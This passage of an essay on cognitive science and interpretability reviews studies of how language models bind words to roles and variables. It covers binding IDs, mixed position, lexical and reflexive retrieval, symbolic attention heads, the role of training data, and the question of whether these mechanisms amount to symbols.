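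Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a version of Meta's LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by the same statement about Bob and Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model answers Bangkok. They then ran the model on a second text with other names and countries, and copied the activations for one country into the first text, keeping everything else fixed. If Peru replaced France, the model would place Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok. They also altered the model's position information as if Alice's and Bob's activations had swapped places. The answers barely changed, so the model was not relying on the names' positions.

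Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations of each name and country. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same tag. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to exchange the tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answers:

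| Tags exchanged | Question about first name | Question about second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the tags on the countries alone made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

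These tags resemble the signatures that Feldman, Barrett and Mac Dermed proposed in place of phases. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that some attention heads compare the tags, which would provide the detection that critics found missing from synchrony models. Adding a tag to each word also avoids the earlier problem with addition, because the model keeps Alice and Bob at separate positions instead of summing everything into one vector.

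Feng and Steinhardt found the tags in every sufficiently large model they examined from the LLaMA and Pythia families. Exchanging tags worked better in larger models. Tags from one kind of text often worked in another. On a task with three names and countries, the model was right 88% of the time with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit and 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, compared with 33% for guessing. Other combinations of the tag vectors also worked as tags, but the model confused pairs whose tags were too similar, much as SHRUTI would confuse items whose phases were too close. On one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism.

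All the names were familiar single tokens, so the experiments tested new combinations of known words. But the same tag worked with different names, which suggests that it would also work with an unfamiliar name that has a usable vector.

### Three ways to find the answer

Language models easily handle texts with two or three pairs of words. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used texts with up to 20 groups of words and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer.

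One way a trained language model can bind words to roles is by position, meaning the clause's number in the list. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", the model finds that pie is in the second clause and retrieves the name from that clause. Tags like Feng and Steinhardt's could record the position.

The model can also search by the name in the question. To answer "What does Ann love?", it looks for the food linked to Ann. This works because "pie" comes after "Ann", so the activations at "pie" can include information about her.

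The same method fails for "Who loves pie?" because these models pass information only forwards, and the activations at "Ann" cannot include anything about a later word. Instead, the model uses "pie" to obtain a pointer to "Ann", then uses the pointer to retrieve the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this mechanism reflexive because the pointer comes from the answer and leads back to it.

To tell the mechanisms apart, they designed pairs of texts for which each would give a different answer:

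| | Pairs, in order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second text | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

The researchers took the model's activations at the last position of the second text and copied them into its run on the original text. They did this at the stage when the model had gathered the information it needed but had not yet found the answer. If the activations encoded "second clause", the model would answer "jam". If they encoded "whatever goes with Ann", it would answer "ale", and if they were a pointer to "pie", it would answer "pie".

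With 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The model relied more on the other two mechanisms there. It mostly used the pointer when the answer came first in its group, and the word in the question when the answer came last.

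A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text to make its answer "cod", a word absent from the original text. Copying the activations at the same stage did not make the model answer "cod", but copying them one layer later did. So at the earlier stage the activations held a pointer to a word that the original text did not contain.

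The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by position, by the word in the question and by the pointer. N is a bell-shaped curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest for positions near the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the three w's are weights fitted to the data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the probabilities from Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Predictions from position alone, treated as exact, scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

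Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When they inserted about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the position information almost disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first. They suggest that this may help explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Turning words into variables

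In "Ann loves pie", the roles of lover and loved thing are already familiar. In the "fep" game, which illustrated Hadley's objection to the blackboard, players must by contrast work out a rule with a variable from two examples. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Meta's Llama 3 70B handles a simpler task of this kind.

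Each prompt followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, with words chosen at random. After "lamp cup lamp" and "tree shoe tree", for example, the model should complete "book rain" with "book". If the examples had been "lamp cup cup" and "tree shoe shoe", the answer would be "rain". The model was right 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" match the second "lamp" with the first and pass on the first one's position in the example instead of the word itself. That position acts as the variable A. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the variables from the two examples to predict that A comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find "book", the word in position A of the unfinished example.

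To separate variables from words, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "lamp cup lamp" and "cup lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the last word is A in the first and B in the second. Copying the output of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other shifted the model towards the answer for the pattern in the source prompt. When the researchers switched off the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off most of the less important heads did not have this effect.

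This partly answers Hadley, because Llama can assign a word to a variable after two examples without changing its weights. However, repetition is common in text, so the model may have learned both patterns in pretraining and only had to select between them. The variables were also only approximately abstract, since the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads contained some information about the particular words.

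### Why the mechanisms develop

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from random starting weights on the ABA and ABB patterns. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two tokens of another. Their transformers, the size of the smallest GPT-2, developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama, but not the other two groups of heads. Instead, the transformers kept the last two tokens in separate parts of the final position's vector, and the pattern determined which token moved to the part that the output stage uses.

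Li and Webb's main measure was the flip rate. They averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. For each new ABA prompt, they then subtracted the ABA average from the activations at the third token and added the ABB average. They did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which the network then gave the answer for the other pattern. A high rate means the same change works whatever the tokens are, so the network must represent the pattern separately from particular tokens.

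The flip rate rose with the variety of the training data:

| What varied | Least variety | Most variety |
|---|---|---|
| Different training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 0% with 50 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Patterns, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 patterns | 95% with 10 patterns |
| Tokens confined to one role | Near 0% with all confined | 98% with none confined |

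The networks trained on 200 prompts had only memorised them. But other networks with low flip rates could do the task on new prompts, so accuracy alone was not enough to tell how a network did it. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply if training continued long after the network had learned the task. With 50 tokens, a much smaller transformer, with about half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it learned the task, compared with 0% for the standard one at the same stage. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity for a solution based on individual tokens.

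The last row of the table bears most directly on systematic generalisation. Some tokens appeared only as A in training and others only as B. When every token is restricted this way, the third token is enough to identify the pattern. If "lamp" has only ever been A, an example ending in "lamp" must be ABA, and the network does not need to compare "lamp" with the earlier tokens. Li and Webb then swapped the roles, making every A token a B token and vice versa. A network that relied on the tokens' training roles would now choose the wrong pattern.

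The networks failed the reversed test when the vocabulary had 100 tokens, all confined to one role, but passed it with 10,000 tokens, regardless of how many were confined. This makes sense if training favours the easier solution, because a network can easily learn the usual roles of 100 tokens, while comparing tokens works equally well for any number. However, the reversed test and the flip rates in the last row are not independent evidence, because Li and Webb measured those flip rates on reversed prompts.

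To pass this test, a network must handle a known word in a new role. In Brakel and Frank's experiment, the animal nouns that appeared as both subjects and objects seemed to make this possible. Li and Webb confined every token to one role in training, so no tokens connected the roles, yet the networks with the large vocabulary still succeeded. However, their roles, A and B, are simpler than subject and object because a network can identify them just from which token repeats.

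### Networks without attention

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that might help it handle variables. The flip rate was still 100% when each position had its own weights in the layers between attention steps, and when queries, keys and values all used the same matrix. It averaged about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product in attention.

They then trained a fully connected network with no attention. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. Like the transformers, it failed the reversed test with 100 tokens when most or all were confined to one role, and passed with 10,000. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

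The tokens in the reversed test had all appeared in training, though in the other role, so these results need not contradict the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues that training cannot make certain fully connected networks handle unseen symbols. The 10,000-token training set had five million prompts with four different tokens each, so each token appeared in about 2,000 prompts on average. Every token had also been a correct answer, because A completes one pattern and B completes the other, so training had adjusted its output vector too.

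The theorem also does not cover networks that use embeddings, such as Li and Webb's, so their results do not contradict it. The results do not show that the network can handle a new word either. To test that, Li and Webb would have to leave some tokens out of training altogether.

Data had the same influence in a task modelled on Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. For example, the network should answer "tall" after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", though the actual tokens were arbitrary. Swapping the estimated tags changed the answer in only 23% of cases with a vocabulary of 5 tokens, but in nearly all cases with larger vocabularies. When each token could serve only as a name or only as an attribute, the rate fell from 100% to 44%. Transformers and fully connected networks both reached 100% under the best conditions.

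Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than the design of the network. Their evidence supports this well for these tasks, but their prompts were short and had a fixed form. Ordinary sentences vary in length, and a fully connected network has different weights for each position, so what it learns about a word in one position may not carry over to another. The flip rate is also less informative for such a network. It has no separate vector for each position, so the researchers had to add the change to the whole hidden layer, and they do not know how the network gets from the pattern to the right token.

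### Do the mechanisms amount to symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic by implementing a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues looked for such a system in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. They trained a second model to imitate its activations using only tensor products of words and roles, followed by a fixed transformation. They replaced the original activations with the imitations on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's accuracy.

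They could also edit a word's role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. In 98% of such edits, GPT-OSS responded as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%. Changing a word's role worked much less well when they edited only the activations at that word, so information about structure is spread over several positions.

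In another test, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings of words and roles out of the imitating model's training. On every task except arithmetic, the imitating model still predicted the missing pairings much better than chance, which suggests that GPT-OSS combines words and roles in a regular way. But the researchers did not withhold these pairings from GPT-OSS itself, so they did not test whether it can put a word in a role that word has never held. They point out that a network might develop structured representations only for the combinations it has met. That could explain how a network with such representations can still fail the hedgehog test.

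They favour Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. Part of their evidence comes from a decoder they trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the final full stop. The decoder was right 71% of the time with the real activations and 96% with the tensor-product imitations. The imitations apparently contained a cleaner version of a structure that was only approximate in the real activations.

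Yang and colleagues also describe Llama's mechanisms as approximate. They think their results support the old claim that abstract thought needs some form of symbol processing, but count against the claim that this processing has to be innate.

Griffiths and colleagues (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026) use symbols to describe the problem a mind has to solve rather than the procedure it uses to solve it. They take this distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. Aerodynamics, for example, explains why birds can fly, but explaining how they do it requires describing their feathers and muscles. Productive and compositional behaviour used to be evidence that the mind's procedure is symbolic too, but networks without built-in symbols now behave in similar ways. Defenders of symbolic procedures therefore need other evidence, which could include findings about how networks work inside.

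The edits to GPT-OSS are evidence of that kind. McCoy and Webb co-wrote the 2026 article with others, and McCoy's later work with Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky goes further by making symbols central to the procedure itself.

The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* defends the opposite view, that symbol systems are useful tools outside the mind and not the basis of intelligence. People learn formal reasoning with effort, and rely on equations and programs to do it well. The essay's main example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a Google DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal language Lean reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, and a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold a year later. General-purpose language models have since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years.

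These achievements are good evidence that a reasoner does not need built-in rules of logic. They reveal little about binding, because a model that writes a proof in ordinary language still has to keep track of which letter stands for which quantity. It could do so with internal tags or variables that nobody designed. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* argues that language models use both nearly discrete and graded representations, and move between them as needed.

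The errors in retrieval fit approximation better than exact implementation. A conventional program that looks up the tenth name in a list does not return the ninth or eleventh by mistake, whereas the models' position information became blurred in this way. A defender of implementation could reply that a symbol system with a noisy memory would make the same errors, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed memory for people's trouble with long sentences. Removing the irregularities from a model's activations could help test this. The model should do at least as well without them if they are only noise, but worse if they carry shades of meaning. The tensor-product imitations left GPT-OSS's accuracy almost unchanged, but only on tasks with exact answers, where shades of meaning matter least.
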